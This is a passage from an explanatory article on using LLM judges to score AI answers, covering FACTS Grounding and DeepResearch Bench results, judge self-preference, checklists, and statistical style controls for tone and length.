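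Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges with human labels using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for acceptable and unacceptable answers. The three judges scored between 70 and 71 out of 100 on whether the document supported an answer, while a judge that approved everything would score about 46. Gemini 1.5 Pro still approved 56% of the answers that people had labelled unsupported, and GPT-4o approved 32%. The judges did worse on whether an answer met the request, scoring between 55 and 61.

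An updated version of the benchmark replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of about 65 for both on a new set of 320 answers, compared with 53 to 60 for the older judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the updated benchmark at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. The judges are wrong often enough that small differences between models are not very informative.

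A single pass-or-fail result also doesn't show why an answer failed. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues check separately whether an answer covers the essential facts and whether it avoids contradictions, and count it as accurate only if it does both. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had similar combined scores, 46.9% and 44.1%, but Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 58.8%). A developer would need those separate figures to know what to improve.

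### Report quality and citation accuracy side by side

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, keep the two kinds of score apart. The benchmark sets 100 research tasks for AI systems that search the web and write long reports. An LLM judge rates each report for comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability, with criteria and weights that it generates for the task. It rates a reference report in the same way, and the published score is

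quality = 100 × (report's rating) / (report's rating + reference's rating),

so a report as good as the reference gets 50. A separate procedure extracts statements with their cited web pages and checks whether the pages support them.

The table gives results for five systems from the first half of 2025. The last column is the average number of supported citations per report.

| System | Report quality | Citation accuracy | Supported citations |
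|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |

Of the 16 systems tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most accurate citations and the lowest report quality. The two systems with the best reports had less accurate citations than Perplexity did. Someone who needs a broad first survey and someone who plans to quote the report without checking it could reasonably choose different systems, but neither could tell which to choose from an average of the two scores.

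To test the quality score, Du and colleagues had experts compare reports on 50 of the tasks. The judge agreed with the experts' preferences in 71.3% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another in 68.4%. A judge with a simple prompt agreed with the experts in only 58.9%, so the criteria and the reference report improved agreement. But the reference reports came from Gemini's research system and the judge was also a Gemini model, which may have helped Gemini rank first. In FACTS Grounding, models rated their own answers about 3% higher on average than other models' answers.

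Agreement with people is also an imperfect measure of a judge when the people make mistakes. In *DeepFact*, experts labeled claims from research reports and then reviewed disputed labels. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds of review. A judge that disagrees with an expert's first label may therefore be right.

### Keeping tone out of the overall rating

Claim checking is supposed to exclude tone, but adding an overall rating based on a general question such as "Which answer is better?" seems to undo that. In the Curie example, averaging precision with a judge's rating put the warm answer ahead.

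One remedy is to ask a narrower question. Chen and colleagues used an overall preference to stop the model from changing the subject, but a judge could simply have decided whether the answer about Leon Wildes explained who he was. The instructions that Wang and colleagues gave their judge include questions of this kind. The judge says whether the answer addresses every part of the request, and rates its completeness from 0 to 2. "I double-checked this for you" has no bearing on either question. (If the user asked for a formal letter, tone is part of the request and should count.)

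Narrow questions reduce the influence of tone but don't guarantee that raters will ignore it. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, an assertive tone still led raters to miss errors when they were asked about accuracy separately, and asking separately helped Wu and Aji's crowdworkers only a little. It can also be hard to judge whether an answer met the request, as the low agreement in FACTS Grounding shows.

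A checklist can break down the question of whether an answer meets the request. For the image questions in the FACTS benchmarks, people wrote a list of essential facts for each question, and the judge decides which of them an answer contains. A list for Leon Wildes might include his profession and the Lennon case. The answer about immigration law would get one point out of two, however polished it was. The correlation between human marks and the share of essential facts the judge found was 0.64. The judge's pass-or-fail verdicts had a macro-F1 of 72, which is higher than the FACTS Grounding judges scored on whether an answer met the request, though the material was different.

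Research benchmarks have also started using checklists. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) adds them to the tasks in DeepResearch Bench to make scoring more precise and easier to reproduce. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang et al.) uses checklists for coverage and presentation and checks citation accuracy separately. Checklist scores, like recall scores, depend on what the list's author includes.

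Style controls keep the general question but try to remove the effect of particular features. Du and colleagues strip citation formatting from reports before the judge rates them, because long or complicated citations can distort its scores. Arena corrects its rankings statistically instead. In a simple version with only length, the predicted chance that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γd))),

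where d is the difference in length between the two answers and γ is the advantage that voters give to length. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, γ accounts for that, and the strengths β no longer have to.

A correction for style covers only the features that someone has measured. Correcting for length and formatting would not adjust for the effect of an answer saying it had been double-checked. It can also remove credit an answer deserves, since raters may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete.

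Evaluators can measure how much tone affects the overall rating by having the judge rate a flat and a warm version of each answer, both making the same claims. If warmth adds 0.10 to the helpfulness rating and helpfulness has a weight of 0.2, the combined score rises by 0.02. That is small enough to ignore when two models are 0.10 apart, but it could decide the order of two models that are 0.01 apart.
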